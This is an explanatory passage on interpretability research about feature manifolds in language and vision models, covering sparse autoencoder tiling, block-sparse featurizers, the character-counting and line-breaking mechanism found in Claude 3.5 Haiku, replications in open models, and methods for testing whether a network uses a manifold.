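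They prove that accurate reconstruction implies capture under certain conditions. Some group of $k$ features must span exactly the manifold's $k$-dimensional space, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. This limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a manifold that spans three dimensions. A dictionary that contains a fine tiling exceeds the limit, because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. The proof also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one that can use negative strengths. With non-negative strengths, two directions can reconstruct only an arc of a circle centred on zero, and reconstructing the full circle takes at least three.

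To see when each regime arises, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Each activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. They then measured how much of each manifold's contribution they could reconstruct from a group of features no larger than the manifold's linear dimension.

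This score was highest with about four active features. With fewer, the SAE split the manifolds across unrelated groups, and with many more, it spread them among redundant features. Even the best setting did not fully capture the manifolds. The eight shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so rebuilding four of them from fixed axes would take roughly ten active features.

The test on a real model used five kinds of SAE, trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, and text about concepts such as temperature, age, colour and weekday. As more features were added to a group, the variance they explained kept rising well after their number had passed the manifold's linear dimension, and only then levelled off, which indicates dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled as cold weather fires at one end of the curve and one labelled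 as extreme heat at the other, and neither label mentions a temperature scale.

Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they fire instead of where they point. They record each feature as on ($s_i=1$) or off ($s_i=-1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_ih_is_i\right)$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the dependence between two features after controlling for all the others. Couplings should be positive between features that jointly span a manifold and strongly negative between features that cover separate regions of one, so either sign can reveal a group.

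The couplings clearly separated the features for colours, weekdays and temperature into three groups. A simpler measure of how often features fire together did too, but cosine similarity between directions did not. This was a small test, with only three features per manifold. When run without labels, the method recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one that seemed to represent measurement uncertainty in scientific text.

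Grouping features that fire together can produce a false manifold if two concepts often occur in the same passages. Their features can end up in one group, and the "manifold" is then a plot of one concept against the other. To test for this, an analyst can vary one concept in the text and hold the other fixed. If the points move along only one axis of the supposed manifold, the group probably contains two concepts. Outside Goodfire, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried several ways of grouping features by firing in vision models, including one based on Ising couplings, without much success.

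### Are the tiles like place cells?

Bhalla and colleagues compare the local way to how place cells divide up a room. The SAE features for years look similar. Many fire over a limited stretch of years, their tuning curves overlap, and no single feature identifies the year.

Other year features fire once every ten years, on a particular final digit. Llama 3.1 splits a four-digit year into a token for the first three digits and a token for the last, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so these features may simply identify that token. Tokenization probably explains why their activity resembles a grid cell's repeated firing more than a place cell's single field.

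The more important difference is that a place cell's firing field exists independently of the analysis, whereas an SAE feature results from a second round of training, with a sparsity constraint that the language model never had. As the circle calculation shows, such a constraint can produce localised tuning from a shape that has no preferred points.

Two results from Bhalla and colleagues suggest that much of the tiling in Llama has this origin. Different kinds of SAE divided the same weekday manifold along differently shaped boundaries. Individual features also matched poorly between SAEs, although the coordinates that the features jointly gave to points on a manifold agreed well. So the manifold seems to be a property of the network, but the boundaries between tiles depend heavily on the SAE.

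Sparsity might still explain part of the likeness if brains are also under pressure to code sparsely. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that an algorithm learning a sparse code for natural images develops localised, oriented receptive fields like those in primary visual cortex. But the SAE would then be a model of the brain's coding, and the likeness wouldn't show that the language model uses a sparse code.

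A direct control would be to generate artificial activations from a smooth curve fitted to the real manifold, with matching noise and intensity, and train the same kind of SAE on them. If the tuning curves have the same widths and spacing as those from the real data, the tiles add no information beyond the curve. Tiles that reappear at the same unexpected places in several SAEs trained on the real data, but not in those trained on the artificial data, would be more interesting. Tiling can also occur without an SAE, as in InceptionV1, where the curve detectors are native units.

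### When a manifold absorbs the dictionary

Researchers often make an SAE larger in the hope of finding rarer concepts. Michaud and colleagues worked out how a manifold could frustrate this. Suppose concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$, and the SAE assigns it $n_i$ of its $N$ features. Training then amounts to choosing the $n_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_ip_iL_i(n_i),\qquad\sum_in_i=N,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on concept $i$. A concept that is only present or absent needs one feature, and any more are useless. A manifold may keep benefiting from extra features, each of which makes the tiling finer.

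Let frequencies fall with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and let every loss fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, finer tilings of common manifolds are worth more than rare concepts, and the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger covers only five times as many concepts. A single manifold can be enough to limit coverage. In one simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold and $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

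Nobody knows whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause concern. To estimate $\alpha$, they measured how often features fire in two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, and found that frequency falls as a power of rank, with an exponent between 0.57 and 0.74. They read this as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the problem disappear. Firing rates may also be a poor guide to how often concepts occur, because tiling changes the firing rates.

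Their best evidence against runaway tiling comes from manifolds on which intensity also varies. When points lay between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, instead of exactly 1, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, one for each end of each axis. This is probably because a narrow tile depends on a threshold. A feature that fires when its input exceeds 0.9 covers 26° on either side of its preferred angle at radius 1, but 63° at radius 2, and it never fires at radius 0.5. The cones that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 have this kind of variation.

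If an SAE tiles a manifold very finely, many of its features should also have near-duplicate directions in the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in the Gemma SAEs. In one of these SAEs, they examined the features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and none of those neighbours ever fired. An SAE trained on InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be accidental copies. Researchers who report that a larger SAE has found new concepts should therefore check whether the new features have nearly the same directions as old ones and fire on adjacent ranges of the same variable.

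### Block-sparse featurizers

A block-sparse featurizer changes the unit of the dictionary from a single direction to a small group of directions, called a block. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, adapted the idea from older work in statistics and signal processing. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g,$$

where $D_g$ holds the $b$ directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ holds $b$ coordinates that can be positive or negative. In the two versions that set a fixed limit, $S$ contains the $k$ blocks with the largest $\|z_g\|$. A third version shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero.

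The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction gives the position on the manifold. The sparsity rule depends only on length, so it doesn't favor splitting a circle into arcs. Rotating the axes inside a block changes nothing, so the individual coordinates shouldn't be read as tuned units.

On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for an SAE. The data had exactly the structure the method assumes, so this tests whether training works, not whether real networks have that structure.

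Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation of the vision model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Identifying 16 active blocks out of 10,000, with three directions per block, takes about 168 bits, while identifying 48 active features out of 30,000 takes about 511. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions overall.

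Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average, so Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. They use the stable rank, which counts linear dimensions by dividing the total variance by the variance along the largest component. The head direction ring with $\sigma=0.075$ encodes only one variable but has a stable rank between three and four, so some of the blocks could also contain a curved code for a single variable.

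In InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves at every orientation and captured the whole ring, while each curve detector or SAE feature covers only part of it. Waves with one, two and three cycles per turn accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Any ring of units with overlapping, bump-shaped tuning curves has such waves, and for the Gaussian ring with $\sigma=0.075$ the shares are 58%, 30% and 10%. The faster waves, which Fel and colleagues present as a new discovery about the network, therefore don't require a mechanism beyond the tuning that researchers had already measured.

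They also argue that the large number of SAE features is an artifact of the method, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the SAE features, since a block describes the same ring without dividing it. The argument doesn't extend to the native detectors, because the network passes their separate activations to its next layer.

In an independent test, Jerpelea and Ananthram tried one version of the method on 64 straight and 64 curved features. The table shows the average share of each feature's variance that its best match recovered, first when features occurred independently of each other and then when some tended to occur together.

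| Method | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Correlated concepts caused errors in the methods that group SAE features after training, but didn't change the blocks' average performance. Manifolds still often split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, and some shapes split in one training run but stayed whole in another on the same data. Changing the number of blocks didn't help, and every feature split when eight blocks could be active instead of four. A modified selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete, raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on the correlated data.

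The opposite error, putting unrelated features in the same block, is worse for anyone looking for manifolds. A block has several dimensions, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three unrelated straight features sharing one. Plotted together, these would look like a three-dimensional concept. Engels and colleagues' indices should help detect such mergers, since unrelated features form a mixture or vary independently. Retraining with several random seeds is another useful check, because an accidental merger is unlikely to recur in every run, whereas a real manifold should reappear, whole or in two pieces.

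Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in DINOv3 and the image-and-text model CLIP were split, and they had to remove several blocks at once to see an effect on a chosen concept. Fel, Kowal and Byun themselves expect, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that block sparsity won't suit every kind of model.

### Comparing named shapes

Once an unsupervised search has produced candidates, an analyst who can guess what one represents can return to labelled data. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a method suited to this stage. The analyst supplies labels and several hypotheses about the shape, such as a line, a circle or separate clusters, and the method compares how well each fits the activations. In tasks that involve reasoning about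 time, Tiblias and colleagues found all three shapes, depending on the feature. The shapes were stable across model families and sizes but changed with the context.

The method can't discover a variable that the analyst hasn't labelled, but it can show that a line fits the activations better than the circle the analyst expected. A plot chosen because it shows a clear circle can't do this. The method's false discoveries would differ from an SAE's, because some shape always fits best even if every candidate is wrong. The best-fitting shape should therefore also predict held-out activations well, and better than the same shape fitted to shuffled labels.

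## A worked case of character counting in a language model

In a study published online in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues combined unsupervised search with labelled data to explain one behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first used a large dictionary of features to find which variables the model computes. They then labelled text with those variables, fitted curves to the activations, and traced the parts of the network that build and compare the curves.

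### Breaking a line that nobody drew

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To continue such text correctly, a model must predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see the right margin, but the model receives only a list of token numbers, without the character count of each token.

For their dataset, Gurnee and colleagues removed all newlines from varied prose. They wrapped the text between words at maximum widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

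The running example limits each line to 50 characters. The first two lines, about engineers choosing a chemical element, have 49 and 47 characters. The third stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters and leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 including the space before it, so the correct prediction is a newline, and Haiku gives it a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters and fits.

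The limit is implicit. The first line has 49 characters, and adding "the" would have made 53, which was too long. The limit could therefore be anything from 49 to 52, and "aluminum" would just fit if it were 51. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model uses the lengths of earlier lines as an approximate limit, but did not test how well it handles uncertainty about the exact number.

### Ten features and one curve

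The researchers first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and interventions and made little progress. They had trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of token position and line width, and had not expected the model to represent line width only at the newline tokens.

The dictionary gave the researchers a better starting point. Its 10 million features came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. For the aluminum prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how features excite or inhibit one another on a single input. Features for the current position in the line and for the width of the previous line fed into features for the distance to the limit. These combined with features for the expected next word to produce the newline.

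Two position features were active on the word "called". One seemed to fire when the line had 35 to 55 characters so far, and the other when it had 45 to 65. To find the other position features, Gurnee and colleagues averaged every feature's activation at each character count and kept the ten with smooth, strongly varying tuning curves. These curves widen towards the end of the line and overlap so that about two features are active at most character counts.

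Averaging the residual stream at layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150 gives 150 vectors, and six principal components hold 95% of their variance. The vectors lie along a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated shape in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of six. Reconstructing the activations from the ten features alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

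A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 despite the curvature. A classifier with one probe for each of the 150 counts has a root-mean-square error of about five characters. The two results are consistent, because an $R^2$ of 0.985 would correspond to an error of 5.3 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150.

An error of five characters is large for the aluminum prompt, where the word exceeds the limit by one character. But these probes read the residual stream after layer 1, and the representation becomes sharper over the following layers. As it sharpens, the similarity between the probes for different counts shows more ringing, which is expected when a curve bends more within a few dimensions.

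### How attention heads build the count

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that moves information between tokens. At token $t$ it computes a query, $W_Qx_t$, and for each token $s$ up to that point a key, $W_Kx_s$. The inner product of the query and a key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ts}$ that add up to 1. The head then adds

$$\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}\,W_{OV}x_s$$

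to the residual stream at token $t$, where $W_{OV}$ is another learned matrix.

Each token enters the model as a vector called an embedding, which already encodes the token's length, the information needed to count characters. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length, and the averages for lengths from 1 to 14 characters formed a rippled circle.

They explain how a head can add up lengths with an idealised example. By default, the head puts all its weight on the last newline, and it shifts a fixed share $\alpha$ to each token that follows. The newline contributes nothing, and every other token contributes a vector along one direction $u$, with a size equal to its length $\ell_s$. The head's output is then

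$$\sum_s\alpha\,\ell_s\,u=\alpha c\,u,$$

where $c$ is the character count. With $\alpha=0.05$, the output at "called" is $2.1u$. This head can count only 20 tokens before it has no weight left to shift.

The real heads are cruder. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. After that, it pushes the estimate towards 40, roughly the length of eight five-character tokens, and adjusts it upwards if the tokens it covers are long and downwards if they are short. If each word, the number and the comma in the aluminum prompt's third line is one token, "called" is the eighth token, and the default of 40 is close to the true count of 42.

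Other heads do the same over different stretches of the line. Each first-layer head's output lies almost along a single direction, and only their sum forms the curve. As a simplified example, suppose one head's output grows along one direction for the first 20 characters and levels off, and a second head's output then starts to grow along another direction. Their sum moves first in one direction and then in the other, so its path has a bend that neither head could produce alone.

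Five attention heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Adding six more from the first two layers raises this to 0.97, because the second-layer heads can also use the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left out the other component of each layer, the multilayer perceptron, because the heads had four times as much effect on the count.

A similar process, using a partly different set of heads, measures the width of each finished line and stores it at the newline token. How the model combines the widths of several lines into one limit remains unknown.

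### How the count meets the line width

At "called", the model represents a count of 42 at the current token and a width near 50 at an earlier newline. It compares the two using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. Each head's query matrix acts on the count and its key matrix on the width, and together they rotate one curve relative to the other. The head's attention score is highest when the count is a certain number of characters below the width.

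A single circle is enough to see how this works. Represent a number $n$ by the point $(\cos\omega n,\sin\omega n)$, and let the head rotate the count forward by $\varepsilon$ characters. For a count $i$ and a width $k$, the score is

$$\cos\bigl(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\bigr),$$

which peaks when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. A representation along a straight line cannot do this. The score would be a multiple of $i\cdot k$, which keeps growing along the line and has no peak near the end.

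A single circle gives a very broad peak. If it makes one turn in 150 characters, a head tuned to 8 characters remaining has a score of 1 at "called" and still has 0.67 twenty characters earlier. Combining waves of one, two and three cycles in equal proportion takes six dimensions and sharpens the peak, so the earlier score drops to −0.08.

The real curve is open and stretched, so it isn't made of exact waves, but such waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. This close fit matters because the boundary heads depend on a linear map that slides the curve along itself. Such a map exists for a curve made of waves but not for most bent curves.

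The evidence for the rotation comes from the weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared the probe vectors for each count with those for each line width, before and after applying a boundary head's matrices. In the residual stream, matching counts and widths were the most similar, but their cosine similarity reached only about 0.25. After the head's transformation, each count was most similar to a slightly larger width, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A random head from the same layer produced almost no structure.

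Several boundary heads work together, each with its own offset. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, just as a single head direction cell fires at the same rate on either side of its peak. The first boundary head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, a second's when 10 to 20 remain, and a third's when 5 to 15 remain. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Two components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining.

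### Whether the next word fits

The last step compares the remaining space with the length of the expected word. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining, $i$, and separately for each next-token length, $j$, with both ranging from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bend only moderately.

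If both sets were perfectly straight and perpendicular, adding a vector from each would place every pair at its own point $(i,j)$ on a grid. The line $i=j$ would separate the pairs where the next word fits from those where it doesn't. "Aluminum" gives $(8,9)$, on the newline side, and "tin" gives $(8,4)$, on the other. In the model's activations, a plane in the first three principal components separates the two groups.

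On real text, the plane separates positions where a newline belongs from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen newline position above a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time. Part of the error arises because the model sometimes expects a different word from the one that follows. The researchers acknowledge that the plane cannot be the whole mechanism, since it does not explain how the model handles words made of several tokens.

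Late features reflect the same decision. Some become active only when the next token is too long for the remaining space, and they raise the probability of a newline. Others become active when the token barely fits, and they lower it. Another group of features, active after a line has ended, tracks how much space the line left unused. This is useful because the next word must be too long for that gap, or it would already have been on the previous line.

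### Changing the count and creating illusions

Gurnee and colleagues first tested the count representation by removing the subspace spanned by its leading components from one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline but hardly changed elsewhere. Removing a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

The second test changed the count itself. At the end of the aluminum prompt, they replaced each activation $a$ with

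$$a-\mu_{42}+\mu_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. They did this at three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens, with a correspondingly lower count for "also". At a limit of 50, "aluminum" fits once the count is 41 or less, so a suitable substitution should remove the newline. Changing only the six leading components was enough to alter the model's line breaking. Substituting the number of characters remaining, within its own two components, also changed the newline prediction.

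This intervention is stronger evidence than the ablation because it moves activity along the curve and changes the answer in a predictable direction. However, the detailed example is a single prompt, and $\mu_c$ can also reflect anything else in the text that varies with position in the line.

The mechanism also suggested a way to mislead the model. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@". This string marks positions in git diffs, which list changes to code, and where it can make sense to count from the marker instead of the newline. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The insertion shifted some of the heads' attention to "@@" and disrupted the newline prediction.

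They then tried 180 two-character strings at the same places. Most lowered the newline's probability somewhat but left it the most likely token. A few, mainly code symbols and delimiters such as ">>" and "}}", had a large effect, and many of these also drew attention away from the newline. The trick also worked when the researchers directly asked the model which of two lines was shorter.

Gurnee and colleagues call these effects "visual illusions", after drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. In both cases a usually informative cue distorts an estimate of length, but the likeness is loose because the model's error comes from specific attention heads that have no known counterpart in human vision. The result is mainly useful as a test of the mechanism, because the researchers chose "@@" after studying the heads.

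### Place cells, boundary cells and number neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells on a straight track, the distance features to boundary cells, and the widening tuning curves to those of number-tuned neurons. They did not analyse brain recordings, so the brain column below comes from separate experiments.

| Point of comparison | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Brain | Status |
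|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping responses cover a range | Ten count features | Place cells | Measured in both, in different kinds of unit |
| Tuning widens at larger values | Count features | Number-tuned neurons | Measured in both; proportional widening only in brains |
| Response depends on distance to a limit | Boundary heads and features | Boundary cells | Measured in both |
| Rotation compares two curves | Traced in the weights | None demonstrated for boundary cells | Likeness only |
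| Position persists without input | No; recomputed at each token | Head direction and grid cells in sleep | A difference |

A dictionary's sparsity constraint can itself divide a smooth curve into pieces, which complicates the comparison with place cells. To address this, Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and found count features with very similar tuning curves in all of them. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the tiling. This is plausible, since a line, unlike a circle, has a natural starting point, and it might explain why Bhalla and colleagues found less agreement between SAEs on weekdays. But the three dictionaries had the same design, so their agreement does not show that the model itself divides the curve. Some count features also split into versions for long lines or for positions near the limit.

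Number neurons resemble the model's character-counting features in that their tuning widens as the preferred value grows. The classic evidence comes from neurons in monkeys and brain scans of people looking at groups of dots. In these studies, the width grows roughly in proportion to the number, so tuning curves have about equal widths on a logarithmic scale. The two features on "called" both span about 20 characters, whereas proportional widening would extend the second from 45–65 to about 45–71. These ranges are too rough to rule out a logarithmic scale, but the widening alone doesn't establish one. The model's tuning could also widen for a different reason, since errors accumulate as the heads add up more token lengths.

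Boundary cells are the closest match in function. In 2008, Trygve Solstad and colleagues described cells in the rat entorhinal cortex that fire along the edges of an enclosure, even when its size changes. Haiku's boundary heads likewise work for any line width. But a rat can see and touch a wall, while the model has to infer the line limit from earlier lines. The rotation of one curve against another has been found only in the model, and boundary cells could get their tuning in many other ways.

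The largest difference is in how the position arises. The joint activity of grid cells stays on a torus, and that of head direction cells on a ring, even during sleep. Haiku's count does not persist in this way, because attention heads compute it again at every token from the preceding tokens. The similar tuning curves are therefore no reason to look for a continuous attractor network in the model.

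### The same task in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models. An informal replication, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and tested several model families. The table gives results for four of them.

| Model | Correct newline predictions | Best probe $R^2$ (layer) | Variance in three components |
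|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | 12–20% | 0.36 (6) | 79% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 (6) | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 (5) | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 (11) | 94% |

The accuracy column for GPT-2 covers models of several sizes, and the other two columns come from one model. Even the largest GPT-2 was far less accurate than the much smaller Pythia-410m, which suggests that exposure to wrapped text matters more than size. In the stronger models, the average activations formed smooth curves ordered by position. SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-9B had hill-shaped tuning curves, with peaks spread across almost the whole line.

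T-Tech used only one line width, which makes the result hard to interpret. With a fixed limit of 150 characters, the count so far and the count remaining add up to about 150, so a probe for one also predicts the other. The curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma also made one turn in about 155 characters, which may be only a phantom oscillation of the kind principal component analysis produces from smooth data. Using several line widths, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would address both problems.

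*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the causal test that the informal replication lacks. It reports a helix in the average activations at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with three components accounting for 96.8% of the variance. Removing these components sharply increased the error in where the model broke lines, at every line width tested. Removing three random dimensions had no effect.

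They also trained a small addition to the model's weights to bring the helix closer to an ideal shape, without rewarding correct newlines. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they copied only the three cleaned-up coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. So the helix is necessary for good line breaking in Llama, but most of the improvement must have come from other changes caused by the training. Copying activations in other low-dimensional subspaces or from later layers recovered much of the improvement.

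A language model can also compare two curves in tasks without line breaks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence that has a set number of words and ends in a given word. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the target length. One responds most strongly early in the sentence, one starts to respond in the middle and one peaks at the end, so their ranges overlap like those of Haiku's boundary heads.

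The same heads respond when the model must infer a length from earlier examples, such as random strings or DNA sequences of equal length. The model stores this length at the mark that closes each string. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at those marks with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end sooner. The stored lengths and the current positions lie on two curved manifolds, and the heads align them so that each position best matches the stored length equal to it. This is the closest known match to Haiku's mechanism, although two of the three researchers also worked on the original study.

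### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether the pattern extends to four other quantities: bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, position in a table and the order of magnitude of numbers. They tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they trained probes and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance in the averages.

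| Quantity | Held-out probe score | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0.98–1.00 | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 0.53–0.57 | 1 |
| Indentation | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 |
| Order of magnitude | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

The scores are accuracies, except those for order of magnitude, which are $R^2$ values. Bassi and Tomar conclude that columns and brackets have one-dimensional manifolds like Haiku's, that indentation and rows have more dimensions, and that order of magnitude has no coherent manifold. In the Gemma models, where SAEs were available, up to 15 of the 20 most variable features for bracket depth had a clear peak. The features for indentation and rows mostly marked the first level or row. For order of magnitude, many features had peaks, but the peaks followed no sensible order.

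These conclusions mix up linear dimension with the dimension of the manifold itself. The table gives linear dimensions, and a quantity with one strong component lies close to a straight line. Haiku's character count lies on a single curve, but it would not count as one-dimensional by the table's measure because the curve bends through six components. Indentation could likewise be a single curved line rather than a two- or three-dimensional manifold.

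Bracket depth is an especially doubtful case. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One component may therefore capture little more than whether a token is inside any brackets. The probes also reached at least 99% accuracy on their training data but only 53% to 57% on new data, compared with about 9% for guessing.

Bassi and Tomar propose that clean manifolds appear when the quantity can be determined from the token itself, which they say is true of brackets and columns. But a bracket's depth generally can't be determined this way, because it depends on all the brackets before it. They suggest that depth and bracket type were correlated in their data, which could explain both the proposed pattern and the poor generalisation.

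They also scored how much each attention head's query matrix rearranges the distances between averages. This "twist" score is one minus the correlation between the distances before and after. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.33 in the Gemma models. Qwen's score is therefore 2.4 to 3.8 times as high, not 4 to 10 times as the paper states. The Qwen heads with the highest scores kept the indentation levels roughly in order, with rank correlations of at least 0.77, but six levels in random order would reach that about one time in ten. The score also covers only the query side, so it cannot show that a head aligns two curves as Haiku's boundary heads do.

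Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the activations along the top three components with those of a token that had a different label. For indentation in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.67, while replacing activations along three random directions lowered it by 0.001. In the abstract, they write that this "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry information relevant to the task, but in the full paper they caution that the test shows what a probe can decode, not whether the model's own output depends on the subspace.

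## Testing whether a system uses the manifold

A probe can recover a variable from activations even if nothing later in the network reads it. GPT-2 small has a well-ordered circle of weekdays, for example, but does hardly better than guessing at weekday arithmetic. Researchers have four main tests of whether an artificial network uses a manifold, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Ablate the subspace that contains the manifold, and compare the damage with that from ablating a random subspace.
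2. Substitute the average activation for one value with the average for another.
3. Move the activation along the curve, through the points between values.
4. Trace the weights that read the position, and work out what they compute from it.

### Ablation and substitution

An ablation usually sets an activation's coordinates in the subspace to zero, or to their average over many inputs. If this hurts performance much more than ablating a random subspace of the same dimension, a later part of the network probably depends on the subspace. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern for the subspace that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

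However, a random subspace is a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace holds on average 6/4096 of the variance, or 0.15%. If the manifold's subspace holds 5%, ablating it removes about 34 times as much variance as ablating the random one. A fairer control would be a subspace that has the same number of dimensions and the same variance but encodes something unrelated.

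Ablation can also do damage by creating activations that the model never produces on its own. For example, replacing the points around a ring with their average moves the activation to the ring's centre, where no input would put it. Later layers may respond erratically to such a point, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the missing information. An ablation that has no effect is ambiguous too, because the network may hold a second copy of the variable elsewhere.

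Substitution subtracts the average activation for the original value and adds the average for another, as Gurnee and colleagues did with character counts. The result is usually close to activations the model produces, and the experimenter can predict the new answer. A change from "Friday" to "Sunday", as predicted, is good evidence because random damage would rarely cause it. But substitution works equally well for unordered categories, so success doesn't show that the curve between the averages matters. The averages can also differ in something other than the target variable, and the test doesn't show how later layers use the difference.

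Some researchers swap only part of an activation. Let $h_o$ be the activation for the original prompt and $h_c$ the activation for a prompt with a different value. If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span a subspace, the new activation is

$$h=h_o+R\left(R^\top h_c-R^\top h_o\right).$$

Distributed alignment search trains $R$ until the swap produces the intended answers. This helps when the analyst doesn't know where the variable is, but the training can find a subspace that the network doesn't use.

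A two-coordinate example shows how. Suppose the first coordinate stores a variable that the network doesn't use, and the output depends only on the second, which is 0 for every prompt. The original activation is $(-1,0)$ and the other prompt's is $(1,0)$. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0,1)$. This changes the second coordinate and therefore the output, even though the network doesn't use the stored variable. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023. One safeguard is to test the learned subspace on a task that wasn't used to learn it.

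### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the curve itself, using the splines they had fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations for weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each task, they also fitted a second spline through the model's output distributions. For weekdays, each distribution contains the probability of each of the seven days and the total probability of all other tokens. They averaged the distributions for each correct answer and took the square root of every probability, which makes the ordinary distance between two points proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

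The weekday outputs also form a ring. When the correct answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and much of the rest on Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have similar distributions. In all four tasks, distances along the two splines have a correlation of at least 0.89, compared with 0.36 to 0.89 for straight-line distances between activations.

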